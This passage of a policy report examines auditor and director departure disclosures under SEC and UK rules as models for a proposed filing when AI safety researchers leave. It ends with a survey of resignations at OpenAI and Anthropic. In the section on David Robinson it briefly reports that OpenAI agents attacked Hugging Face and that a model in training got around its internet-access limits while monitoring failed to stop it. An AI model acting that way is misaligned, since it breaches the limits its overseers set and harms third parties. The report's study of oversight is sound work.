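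The company must also state whether, in its last two fiscal years or since, it disagreed with the auditor over accounting principles, financial disclosure or the scope of the audit. A disagreement counts only if it involved decision-makers on both sides and was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had they not settled it. SEC staff count settled disagreements as well as unresolved ones, although Thomson Reuters and Cooley both describe these as unresolved matters. A company that had no disagreements must say so, as the SEC (2011) confirmed in published answers to companies' questions.

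The company must also disclose "reportable events", which occur when the auditor has told it any of the following:

- the company lacks adequate internal controls;
- the auditor can't rely on what management says, or doesn't want its name attached to management's accounts;
- the audit needs to be much wider;
- new information casts serious doubt on earlier accounts or audit reports.

An auditor's spoken advice is enough to trigger the duty to disclose. A "material weakness" in internal controls counts even if the company has since fixed it, but a less severe "significant deficiency" does not count by itself. A company with no reportable events can leave the subject out, so readers have to take silence to mean there were none.

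Finally, the company asks the departing auditor for the reply letter, addressed to the SEC, and files it as an exhibit. If the auditor refuses, the company must report the refusal.

### Whether the company must give a reason

None of these questions covers why the auditor left. Thomson Reuters says that neither Form 8-K nor Regulation S-K requires companies to give the reasons for the change, and that companies frequently omit them.

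Item 304 does not generally require a company to give a reason for changing auditors, although one piece of SEC staff guidance seems to suggest otherwise. The SEC (2008) described the auditor's reply letter as stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's statements "concerning the reasons for the change". The best reading is that the letter covers any reasons the company chooses to give. The company must disclose the reason if the auditor leaves because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, has revoked its registration.

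Item 304 is therefore closer to a form with questions about events than to the free-form baseline exit filing. Readers must infer the reason from the events, and a company can discourage the inference. In January 2012 Suffolk Bancorp dismissed its auditor, Grant Thornton, before the audit of its 2011 accounts was finished. The bank disclosed a disagreement over how it calculated part of its allowance for loan losses, but said this was not why it had dismissed the auditor. An outsider cannot tell from the bank's statement whether that was true. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork* (Kim, Mande and Son, 2023) opens with this example.

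### How the filings read

Companies mostly answer Item 304 of Regulation S-K by repeating the rule's wording. A company that hired PricewaterhouseCoopers in September 2008 reported that, over the previous two fiscal years and since, it "did not consult with PwC regarding any of the matters or events set forth" in two numbered paragraphs of the rule. A reader would have to look up those paragraphs to learn what the company hadn't consulted PwC about. PLI, which trains lawyers, reprints the passage on its securities blog and calls the auditor change very straightforward.

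Thomson Reuters supplies a template for the same statement, with blanks for the dates and the new auditor's name, even though the rule doesn't explicitly require the statement when there is nothing to report. Some companies add that the audit committee "considered all relevant factors, including any non-audit services previously provided". Cooley says companies must repeat the 8-K disclosure in the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings, and that they commonly reuse the wording the following year.

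A company can leave out why its auditor changed even when another rule requires it to explain a resulting delay. If losing an auditor makes its annual report late, the company must explain the delay on Form 12b-25 in reasonable detail, which a Thomson Reuters note interprets as "more than mere boilerplate". According to the same note, the company can comply by referring to its Form 8-K on the auditor change and stating that the change prevents it from filing on time. But the Form 8-K doesn't have to give a reason for the change.

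In *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?*, Calderon, Ofobike and Cheh read a small sample of these filings that they considered representative. They found boilerplate and a check-the-box approach to the rule, with little or no insight into why companies changed auditors. Several changes followed warning signs such as serious control problems or doubts about the company's survival, and many companies were less than forthright in describing these signs. Calderon and colleagues concluded that neither auditors nor their clients seemed to take the requirements seriously. The study is good evidence of how the filings read, but even boilerplate filings could help predict trouble.

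### Resignations and dismissals

The most informative word in the filing may be "resigned". An auditor that resigns gives up a paying client, which it would rarely do without a strong reason. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors don't normally resign late in an audit unless the client carries a risk they can't manage in other ways. The word "dismissed" could mean that the company wanted a lower fee, a fresh look at its controls, or a more compliant accountant.

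Jeffrey Burks of the University of Notre Dame and Jennifer Stevens of Ohio University call auditor resignations a clear signal of accounting problems or heightened audit risk. But companies label the vast majority of auditor changes as dismissals, according to Burks and Stevens's abstract, which Marsh reprinted in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*. Many of these labels are surely accurate, since companies replace auditors to save money, but others may cover departures that both sides wanted. The company writes the filing and has an incentive to choose "dismissed" when either word is defensible. An auditor that wants to leave can also quote a fee the client will refuse, and the client can then truthfully report a dismissal.

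Exit filings would probably have the same problem in reverse. "Resigned" is the ordinary word for an employee who leaves for a better job, and a developer that had pushed a researcher out could let her resign. If a rule required only the type of departure, readers would learn very little from either word.

### What the bare change tells a reader

The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) reports how often companies changed auditors before a "Big R" restatement, whatever reasons they gave for the change. In these serious restatements, a company announces under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K that investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts. From 2005 to 2024, an average of 29% of companies with such a restatement had changed auditors in the year before. Among companies generally, an average of 11% changed auditors each year, and the yearly figure stayed between 8% and 13%.

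These percentages run from restatements back to auditor changes, while an investor who has just seen a change wants to know the chance of a restatement. Bayes' rule turns them around, given a base rate, which is the share of all companies that restate in a year. With an illustrative base rate of 2%:

$$P(\text{restatement} \mid \text{change}) = 0.02 \times \frac{0.29}{0.11} \approx 5.3\%$$

The PCAOB's own rate of around 3% a year would give about 7.9%. Either way, companies that change auditors are about 2.6 times as likely as companies overall to announce a serious restatement within a year, but more than nine in ten of them don't. The likelihood ratio is slightly higher, about 2.7, because it compares companies that restated with those that didn't, instead of with all companies.

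A ratio of 2.7 is useful, and a company can't lower it by changing its wording. But it doesn't show that disputes cause the pattern. The PCAOB's figures don't separate resignations from dismissals or adjust for the kind of company. Small companies in poor financial health may both change auditors and restate more often. A new auditor may also find honest mistakes that the old one missed, in which case the change would help cause the restatement.

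### The date against the words

Burks and Stevens tested whether a company's disclosures about an auditor change help predict restatements, beyond the fact of the change itself. They examined some 1,400 dismissals, according to Roddel (2021), *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*. Companies that disclosed disagreements or other concerns raised by the auditor were not systematically more likely to restate than companies that disclosed none.

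The date of the dismissal was a better predictor. A later restatement was roughly 40% more likely when the dismissal came in the third or fourth fiscal quarter, or during the audit work after the year's end. Companies almost always engage their auditor early in the fiscal year, so a later dismissal usually means that the company changed its mind within months. Burks thinks a developing dispute over possible errors is a leading explanation. Yet companies that dismissed their auditor late were no more likely to disclose a dispute than those that did so early.

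If the same 40% applied to serious restatements, a late dismissal would raise the investor's estimate from 5.3% to about 7.4%. This is rough because Burks and Stevens studied a different sample and the 5.3% already includes some late dismissals. In an earlier draft, the odds of a restatement within two years doubled after a dismissal later than the second quarter, and the odds of a material weakness quadrupled (Roddel 2017, in *Investors*). The newer, smaller figure is safer to use.

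The finding about disclosed disagreements is less certain than Roddel's headline suggests. Burks himself describes such disclosures as uncommon, which makes their effect hard to detect. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 5% of the 1,400 companies, or 70, disclosed a disagreement, and that 10% of companies normally restate. If 14% of the disclosing companies restated, an increase as large as the one for late dismissals, a standard statistical test would detect it only about one time in five.

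Real disagreements could also fail to show up because companies willing to admit a dispute may be more honest than average, and their honesty could offset the bad news in the admission. The abstract's claim covers only restatements and delistings, which leaves open whether the disclosures help predict material weaknesses.

Kim and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to small numbers. They read the filings on auditor changes from 2003 to 2017. About 10% of the changes came after the fiscal year had ended but before the auditor had signed its report, and the researchers compared these with changes in the fourth quarter and in the first three quarters. Companies that switched in the middle of the audit were riskier on several measures. They were also more likely to announce a restatement, or to receive a warning about their survival, in the first year with the new auditor.

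If companies followed the rule, the group with the most trouble should have disclosed the most. Kim and colleagues found that adverse disclosures instead became rarer with each step up in risk, so the riskiest group disclosed the least. In their abstract, they say only that they did not find more disclosures in the riskiest group. Share prices also fell further around these late changes than around the others, so investors seem to have inferred the risk from the date even though the text gave them less information.

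Other explanations of the timing pattern remain possible. A new auditor hired mid-audit has little time to learn the business and may make mistakes, and a company may honestly believe that its auditor misunderstands its finances. Burks and Stevens considered whether handover problems cause the pattern, but their analyses pointed to undisclosed conflict instead. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* (Her, Howard and Son, 2019) also linked the date of a termination to how risky the client was. The evidence on timing is therefore fairly consistent, but most late dismissals are still innocent, because a small chance remains small after a 40% increase.

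A dismissal early in the year can also be a sign of trouble. Blue Wave Group told the SEC that it had kept its auditor longer than it wanted because it "felt trapped" with an annual report due. A company that waits like this fires its auditor early in the next year, when a dismissal looks routine.

Timing would be harder to interpret for AI safety staff, because companies don't reappoint researchers each spring as they do auditors. The nearest equivalents might be a departure shortly before a model's release, or one shortly before the researcher was due to receive shares, which would cost her money as resigning costs an auditor its fees. A developer could omit these dates from a free-form statement, so the rule would have to require them.

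### What the reply letter adds

The departing auditor's reply letter was supposed to stop companies from giving a false account of the auditor change. Most of its effect comes before the company files its Form 8-K. Thomson Reuters notes that companies typically send the auditor a draft and obtain its approval. The letter investors see is usually a sentence or two in which the auditor agrees with the statements about itself, often adding that it has no basis for agreeing or disagreeing with the rest.

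The auditor's letter adds little to the filing and almost nothing about motive. An auditor knows whether it warned the company about its controls, but not whether the board dismissed it for that warning or for its fees, so it can't contradict a board that says it wanted to save money. The letter is a weak check even on events, since Burks and Stevens found the disclosures uninformative although the auditor could object to them.

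The letter may still prevent outright lies, because a company that denied a documented disagreement would have to expect its former auditor to contradict it in a public exhibit. Nobody can measure this effect from the filed letters, since the company would have corrected its draft before filing. The SEC has also worried about companies that skip the process. In 1988 its chief accountant asked the accounting profession to consider requiring departing auditors to notify the SEC themselves if the company failed to file the Form 8-K or the letter on time (Coulson 1988, *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*, memo to the SEC chairman).

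If Dr. Ortiz could reply to an exit filing, her developer would presumably show her a draft too. She could probably get it to delete a false claim that she had raised no concerns. The two sides would then look for wording that neither would dispute in public, such as "personal and professional reasons." She would also be bargaining alone, whereas an accounting firm has its own lawyers and a regulator that expects it to answer.

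### British statements by departing auditors

The United Kingdom has gone further and required the auditor to explain. Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, as first passed, every departing auditor had to give the company a statement. If the company had listed shares, the statement had to set out the circumstances connected with the auditor's departure. The auditor of any other company could instead state that there were no circumstances that shareholders or creditors needed to know about. An auditor that ignored the duty committed an offence.

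The act also required the company to send a statement of circumstances to its shareholders or ask a court for permission not to. The court could agree if the auditor was using the statement to get needless publicity for something defamatory. Unless the company went to court, the auditor sent a copy to the public register of companies.

Auditors mostly copied the act's wording. The usual statement was a single sentence saying there were no circumstances connected with their ceasing to hold office that they considered should be brought to the attention of members or creditors. For listed companies, the statement was often a line or two about a competitive tender or a failure to agree on fees. Having the auditor write the statement instead of the company didn't remove the reasons for caution, since a departing auditor also fears being sued and wants other companies to hire it.

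Parliament narrowed the duty in the Deregulation Act 2015 as part of a wider effort to cut paperwork. Auditors of private companies had been spending time on large numbers of statements about routine departures, which told shareholders very little. For most companies other than listed ones, banks and insurers, an auditor no longer has to make a statement when its term ends. It also doesn't have to make one if it leaves for one of a few exempt reasons, such as the company no longer requiring an audit, and has nothing to bring to anyone's attention. Auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers must always file a statement, and must now give "reasons" instead of "circumstances".

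The narrower duty may work better for private companies, because readers can now learn something from the fact that a statement was filed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 auditors leave in a year, 50 of them after a dispute. If all 1,000 file the same sentence, readers can't tell which departures followed a dispute. If 800 of the routine departures no longer require a statement, the remaining 200 include all 50 disputes, so the chance that a given statement follows a dispute rises from 5% to 25%, whatever its wording. This gain depends on auditors not claiming an exemption they don't have. An exit rule could likewise exempt departures such as retirement, provided the leaver had to confirm that the exemption applied.

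### What would settle the point

The evidence suggests that an auditor change and its date predict trouble better than the company's stated reasons. Disclosed disagreements may carry no information, or they may just be too rare for a sample of 1,400 to show it. More data could answer that. Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes Database* covers changes since 2000 and records whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether it agreed with the company's account, and whether accounting issues were involved. With the invented rates used above, a researcher would need about 480 disclosed disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the restatement rate from 10% to 14%. If 5% of dismissals involve a disclosed disagreement, that would take nearly 10,000 dismissals, or close to twenty years of filings if 5,000 companies changed auditors at the PCAOB's average rate.

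Researchers could use the same data to test whether the reply letter is useful. If companies whose auditors disagreed or refused to write later restated far more often, the letter would be worth having even though it is usually routine. Researchers would need to compare these companies with others that changed auditors in the same quarter, because otherwise the date might explain the difference.

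A larger sample would still leave out trouble that never came to light. A company that successfully shops for an opinion may never restate, so it would appear clean in the data. Regulators could get around this by asking companies why they dismissed their auditors, which Burks suggests the PCAOB and the SEC should do routinely. There is at least one precedent. When SEC staff asked Blue Wave in 2010 why it had fired its auditor, the company complained that the auditor had misled it about its expertise and had assigned it a main contact who was "an associate still in school, not a seasoned professional".

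Blue Wave's answer was far more specific than a standard filing, but it gave only one side of a dispute. For a proper test, the regulator could draw a few hundred auditor dismissals at random and question the company and the auditor separately, with access to their correspondence. It could then count how many companies that reported no disagreements had in fact had one. If few had, the filings would be accurate but short on detail, and better questions might improve them. If many had, companies would be giving false answers to a question the SEC already asks, and rewording it would do little unless someone checked the answers.

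## Whether the person leaving will say more: directors and executives

Unlike a departing auditor, a director who resigns has no firm behind her, may want a seat on another board, and has often known her colleagues for years. That makes her a closer match for Dr. Ortiz. If a right to reply gets directors to tell the truth, it might work for safety researchers too. Most of the research covers independent directors, who oversee the managers but don't work at the company.

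### What Item 5.02 requires

Item 5.02 of the SEC's *Form 8-K* requires the most disclosure when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because she disagrees with the company about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this. The company must then give the date, list her committee seats, and briefly describe the circumstances that it believes caused her to leave "in whole or in part".

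She can add to the public record too. If she has written to the company about why she is leaving, it must file what she wrote. The company must also show her its own account by the day it files. If she replies with a letter saying whether she agrees, the company must publish the letter within two business days.

For every other departure, including any senior officer's, the company has to report only that it happened and when. If a finance chief resigned because she thought the accounts were false, Item 5.02 would not require the company to explain why she left.

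The baseline exit filing lets a developer pick the least revealing of several true reasons for a departure. Adding the phrase "in whole or in part" from Item 5.02 would improve it, because the developer would then have to mention a dispute over testing even if that was only a minor reason.

### How a company avoids the description

The company decides whether there was a disagreement. If it decides there wasn't, it doesn't have to describe one, file any letters from the person leaving, or invite a reply.

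In 2006, after an investigation by its chairman, Hewlett-Packard's board asked a director suspected of leaking to the press to resign. Another director, the venture capitalist Thomas Perkins, quit in protest at how the chairman and the board had handled the matter. HP reported his resignation without giving a reason, on the theory that he had quarreled with the chairman and not with the company. Perkins disputed HP's account in writing and pressed it to publish his reasons, and in September HP filed a fuller version.

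The SEC ruled against HP in May 2007. Staff guidance that PwC reproduces now treats an objection to how a chairman and board handle a suspected leak as a disagreement with the company. But HP's first account might well have stood if Perkins had not challenged it. He was a founder of a famous investment firm and, unlike most safety researchers, didn't need the company's money or anyone's recommendation.

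An AI developer could make the same argument about Dr. Ortiz, saying she disagreed with her manager about a schedule but did not disagree with the company's safety policy. A rule could block this argument by covering any objection to a decision about testing, releases or staffing, whoever made the decision.

### Four disagreements in 3,825 resignations

Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected by hand 54,404 Form 8-K filings from 2016 to 2024. The filings came from companies now in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and included 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Companies attributed four of these resignations to a disagreement, often only after the dispute had become public.

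That is about 0.1%, but it probably understates how often companies follow the rule. The total includes executives, whose disagreements companies don't have to report, and leaves out companies that failed or dropped out of the index, where bitter resignations may be more common. Eckstein and Granov also found that 293 of the 500 companies used three or more phrases for departures, such as "retire" and "not stand for re-election", and suspect that companies choose their words to soften the news. The varied wording is weaker evidence, because retiring and not standing for re-election are different things.

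Individual cases are more persuasive. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company reported no disagreement. In April 2023, press reports said he had been frustrated with its spending on the metaverse and had raised this at a board meeting before he left. Tesla's chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, resigned in September 2018 after less than a month, citing no concerns about the company's leadership or financial reporting. Within days, CNBC reported that he had felt ignored when he raised problems with Elon Musk's plan to take the company private. Since Morton was an officer, Tesla had no duty under Item 5.02 to explain why he left.

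Suppose that 5% of the 3,825 resignations, or about 191, involved a disagreement. Companies would then have left the disagreement out of 187 of those filings, or 98%. Since filings on ordinary departures would all be silent too, the likelihood ratio of a silent filing, comparing disagreements with ordinary departures, would be about 0.98, and a reader would learn almost nothing from one. A disclosed disagreement would be very informative. Aslam Rawoof, a securities lawyer quoted in Benesch's *Aslam Rawoof Quoted in Agenda Article on Disclosure Transparency in Corporate Governance*, said such disclosures are so rare that he would assume "something very significant must have happened".

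### What directors write when they do write

From 1979 to 2004, a company had to disclose a disagreement with a departing director only if the director wrote a letter describing it and asked the company to make it public. The SEC had proposed a broader rule in 1978 but narrowed it when companies objected. After Enron's collapse it returned to its original idea, and since 23 August 2004 a company has had to disclose any such disagreement that its officers know about, even if the director writes no letter.

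*Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017) covers disputes from 1995 to 2006, mostly under the old rule. Of about 1,100 resignations that came with a letter from the director, it classifies 181 as arising from a dispute. The companies in these disputes were mostly small, had been performing poorly, and were more likely than others to lose their stock-exchange listing in the following year. Share prices fell significantly when the news came out, and fell more when the director also worked for the company. The drop was especially large when the director accused managers of serving themselves, or objected to the company's strategy or financing.

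In an interview for his university (Gerdes, *Boardroom Brawls*), Agrawal said that companies tended to disclose the minimum, given what the director had raised, while directors "often don't hold back". He also said that when the director's letter was detailed, the company's response often was too. That is good evidence for letting the person leaving write first. A developer that knows Dr. Ortiz's letter will appear beside its own statement can't gain much by leaving out what she has already written.

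But these directors had chosen to write. They were more likely than others to be entrepreneurs, venture capitalists or investment bankers, and to have joined the board recently. People like that can usually get through a quarrel without much harm to themselves. The study can't show how the right to publish a letter would affect someone who wants to avoid a quarrel.

### What a vague reason predicts

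Most directors who leave give a harmless reason or none. To test whether those reasons were believable, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, compared the reasons independent directors gave with how the companies performed before and after the resignation. When directors gave no reason, or one that was ambiguous or impossible to verify, the company tended to do badly both before and after they left. Directors were also more likely to resign when they had a strong reputation to protect and when the company was about to do badly.

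Investors seem to have partly understood this. Share prices fell and analysts cut their forecasts when a director gave one of these reasons. The reaction was milder when the company was reporting good results or investors already had plenty of information about it.

So a vague reason can be a warning, which supports the view that standard wording carries information. A vague reason is informative only because other directors give reasons that readers can check, such as a new job that bars them from sitting on boards. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of directors who see trouble coming give a vague reason and 40% of other directors do. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.40, or 1.75, so a reader who thought trouble was 10% likely would raise her estimate to about 16%.

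The pattern in the study is hard to reconcile with directors simply telling the truth, and it is stronger evidence on whether they do than the few disputes that reach the newspapers. But it doesn't prove that any particular director lied. A director may leave a struggling company because she is ill, and struggling companies may write worse filings about everyone.

### Departures that nobody expected

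In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) looked for departures that were hard to explain and ignored the stated reasons. Companies seldom had to give reasons before August 2004, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues doubted the later ones because of Bar-Hava and colleagues' findings.

They compared the lists of directors that 2,282 companies sent shareholders each year between 1999 and 2010 and found 7,154 departures of independent directors. They then used a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year from factors such as age, other jobs, committee seats, attendance and the company's recent results. Being 70 or older mattered by far the most. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying was above 75%, and about 30% of departures were surprises.

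In the twelve months after a surprise departure, companies had more trouble than otherwise similar companies. The last column below shows the average plus the estimated increase.

| Event within 12 months | Average company | After a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement involving irregularities | 1.6% | about 2.0% |
| Class action alleging securities fraud | 3.8% | about 4.7% |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | about 15.1% |
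| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | about 21.9% |

Their shares also returned roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month less than shares of companies that lost no independent directors. Expected departures had no such effect.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues think directors leave because they see trouble coming. They tested the alternative, that losing a good director causes the trouble, using 124 cases in which a director had died. If the loss caused the trouble, companies should also have suffered after these deaths, but they did not. The test may have missed a moderate effect, since 124 deaths is a small sample and the bad events are uncommon, but their reading also fits what Bar-Hava and colleagues found.

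The effect is little help in judging a single departure, because an increase from 18.8% to 21.9% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The ratio for an auditor change as a sign of a serious restatement is about 2.7, though that figure doesn't adjust for the type of company. A regulator could build a similar model for safety staff, using their length of service and the dates they receive shares, but an unexpected departure would raise a 10% estimate only to about 12%.

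Fahlenbrach and colleagues also found that for about half of the departures they could date after the 2004 change, the company either filed no Form 8-K or first announced the departure in its annual mailing to shareholders. If listed companies so often fail to report even the fact and date of a departure on time, a regulator would need its own list of safety staff to know which exit filings were missing.

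### Why leavers stay quiet

Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which Corporate Board Member magazine and PricewaterhouseCoopers asked directors who had quit a board, or planned to, why they were leaving. About 26% named worries about personal liability or reputation. Item 5.02 wouldn't require a company to report such a worry, since it isn't a disagreement, but directors will admit things in a survey that rarely reach a filing.

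Directors have a career reason to be cautious about what they say when they leave. Eckstein and Granov argue that other companies see a director who resigns in protest as a troublemaker. They cite Cassandra Marshall's study of 278 resignations after boardroom disputes, which found that the directors who resigned had a net loss of 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Older directors give up seats anyway, so some of that loss may be unrelated to the protest.

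Concern for reputation can also encourage people to speak. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, studied 52 directors who announced their resignations publicly. Those who left quietly were typically retirees in their mid-sixties, while those who spoke up tended to be younger, to have active careers, and to be leaving companies that were doing badly. They may have wanted to distance themselves from a failure before it became public. A safety researcher who expects a disaster has a similar motive, and other researchers may respect her for speaking. But a rival developer deciding whether to hire her might think more like the boards in Marshall's study.

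Directors who dissent seem to suffer less for it if they stay on the board. Eckstein and Granov cite research on Chinese boards, where companies must publish independent directors' dissenting votes. It found that dissenters eventually got more outside opportunities and faced less risk of sanctions. That favors an exit form with a question about whether the person leaving objected in writing while she worked there. She would already have taken the risk in the ordinary course of her job, and the developer would only have to report it.

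Directors who resign in protest can also be sued. At Puda Coal, three independent directors discovered that the chairman had taken and sold most of the company's assets, then resigned and left him as the only director. In 2013 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a claim that they had breached their duty to shareholders. Another judge ruled similarly that year in a case involving Fuqi International, a jewelry company operating in China.

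Fuqi also shows how little "personal reasons" can reveal. The company gave that explanation for departures in June and July 2011 and in mid-January 2012. Then, in a filing dated 27 January, two directors blamed management for mishandling an investigation by the board's audit committee, and a third objected that managers had hired an accounting firm without the committee's approval. Investors already knew that Fuqi had accounting problems, but not that its directors were leaving over them. Some of the earlier departures may have been for personal reasons, but a reader of the filings could not have told which. The judge's decision did not distinguish the directors who protested from those who left quietly.

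Neither ruling decided that anyone was liable, and an ordinary employee doesn't owe shareholders what a director owes them, so this fear would not stop Dr. Ortiz from writing, but money might. Bar-Hava and colleagues expected directors to hide their reasons partly to protect the value of the shares they still owned, and safety researchers often hold shares too. Executives usually have severance pay at stake as well, which companies commonly offer in return for a promise not to criticize them. Item 5.02 exposes some of these agreements, because a company must describe material new pay agreements with its top executives. An investor who finds a nondisparagement clause there knows not to take the executive's silence as agreement. Researchers at AI developers have faced such clauses too, most famously at OpenAI, but no filing would reveal them unless an exit rule required it.

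### A test using the 2004 rule change

Before August 2004, readers learned of a dispute only if the director wrote a letter and wanted it published. Since then, companies have had their own duty to disclose disagreements. If that duty works, they should have disclosed many that no director had put in writing.

A researcher could collect every disagreement disclosed under Item 5.02 and count those where the director had not written a letter and the press did not already know. A large number would mean that companies do report disputes against their own interest when the law requires it. If there were almost none, nearly everything readers learn would depend on the person leaving, and an exit rule should mainly protect that person.

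It would be harder to find out whether a letter that contradicts the company predicts trouble. If disclosed disputes raised the chance of a bad event only as much as surprise departures do, from 18.8% to 21.9%, a researcher would need about 1,300 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Agrawal and Chen had 181, but their results on share prices and delistings suggest that the real effect is larger, in which case a few hundred might be enough.

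Shareholder lawsuits sometimes make board minutes and emails public. A researcher could use these records to find directors who fought with management shortly before leaving but said nothing publicly, then check what the company filed. This could show how often companies with a documented fight reported no disagreement, though not how common hidden disputes are, because the sample would contain only companies in trouble. If most of these companies reported no disagreement, an exit rule copied from Item 5.02 would fail in the cases that matter most, unless it gave everyone who leaves the right to reply, whether or not the developer admitted to a dispute.

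## What AI developers and departing safety staff have written so far

No law has yet made an AI developer explain why a safety researcher left, but several people who left have published their reasons, and the developers have usually commented. Each side chose its own words, as a developer would under the baseline rule. These statements are the closest thing to evidence on whether exit filings would read like filings on auditors and directors, but they come from a few famous resignations, which may not be typical.

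### Two farewells from one team

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in the same week of May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist, wrote on X that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. He did not mention that he had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier.

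Leike first posted only "I resigned". Days later he wrote that safety had taken second place to products, that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The last claim is the easiest to check, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. In the month Leike resigned, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got it.

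Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left a few weeks before them. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. That is a forecast, so no outsider could check it. But he also disclosed that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and expected to lose shares worth, by his estimate, about 85% of his family's wealth. Journalists could check what he said about the agreement, and they soon found a copy.

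### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees would normally expect to keep their vested units, the ones they had already earned, when they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose their vested units. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which employees turned units into cash, so they might hold valuable units they couldn't sell.

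The secrecy clause made every former employee's silence ambiguous. She might have had no complaint, or she might have signed.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units. He said the clause embarrassed him and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that company documents signed by executives, including Altman, gave OpenAI similar powers. Before the end of the month OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their units whether or not they had signed. It removed the promise not to criticize the company from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except those whom OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that July that some of its severance agreements had contained a similar promise, and that it had removed it.

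Former employees are still bound by ordinary confidentiality duties. A former employee may now call her old company reckless, but she generally can't publish the unreleased test result that convinced her. We expect letters from people in that position to contain plenty of opinion and few new facts.

### Three resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he left on 9 February. He published his letter to colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that he had achieved what he came to do, that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for people to act on their values. He hoped to write and perhaps study poetry. The letter lists the projects he worked on but no decision he opposed. Frank Landymore, a reporter at Futurism, called it "painfully devoid of specifics".

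An exit filing could truthfully have given any one of those reasons, and news outlets differed in which they emphasized. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* put the poetry degree and the warning about the world into one headline. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma's letter was less specific, making that complaint about himself, "the organization" and society at large in the same sentence.

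Sharma does seem to have written down the specifics. In a footnote, he names two internal documents where he discussed the pressure in greater detail, one on planning for high-risk worlds and one on internal transparency and accountability. He says he would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent it. A question about written objections might have revealed these documents, or Anthropic might have classed them as proposals and answered no.

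Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after four months there and an earlier job at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he announced his departure on X on 7 September. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two days later, the post had more than 115 million views.

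His case is awkward for anyone drafting an exit rule. He researched how to train AI models at both companies, according to Nolan. Because that isn't safety work, the baseline exit filing would not cover the most widely read resignation the field has had. He also did not describe a dispute over a particular decision. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what racing would lead it to do. If a filing had asked whether he had objected to any decision about testing, Anthropic could perhaps have truthfully answered no.

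A legislature could extend the rule to everyone who builds models, but the added filings would be less informative. Suppose a developer loses 40 safety staff a year, four of them over disputes, and 360 other technical staff, six of them over disputes. The wider rule would add six disputes and 354 ordinary departures to the record. If a yes to the question about written objections is six times as likely after a dispute as after an ordinary departure, a yes would raise a reader's estimate that the person left over a dispute from 10% to 40% for safety staff, but only from under 2% to about 9% for the others.

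David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, and his three and a half years there made him "among the longest-tenured employees," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then fixing them guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing with the models' abilities.

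Robinson gave readers more to check than Sharma or Coxon did. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) describes two serious incidents that he cited. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. OpenAI had already disclosed both incidents, so Robinson added only an insider's judgment of what caused them.

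### What the companies said in reply

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports Anthropic's reply to Coxon, and Mint reports OpenAI's reply to Robinson. The table lists these and earlier replies alongside the departing staff's own accounts.

| Leaver | Reason given | What a reader could check | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety came second to products | Whether his team got the computing power it was promised | Altman was sad to see him go and agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" |
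| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Lost confidence in the company | The exit agreement | Altman apologized for the clause on vested units |
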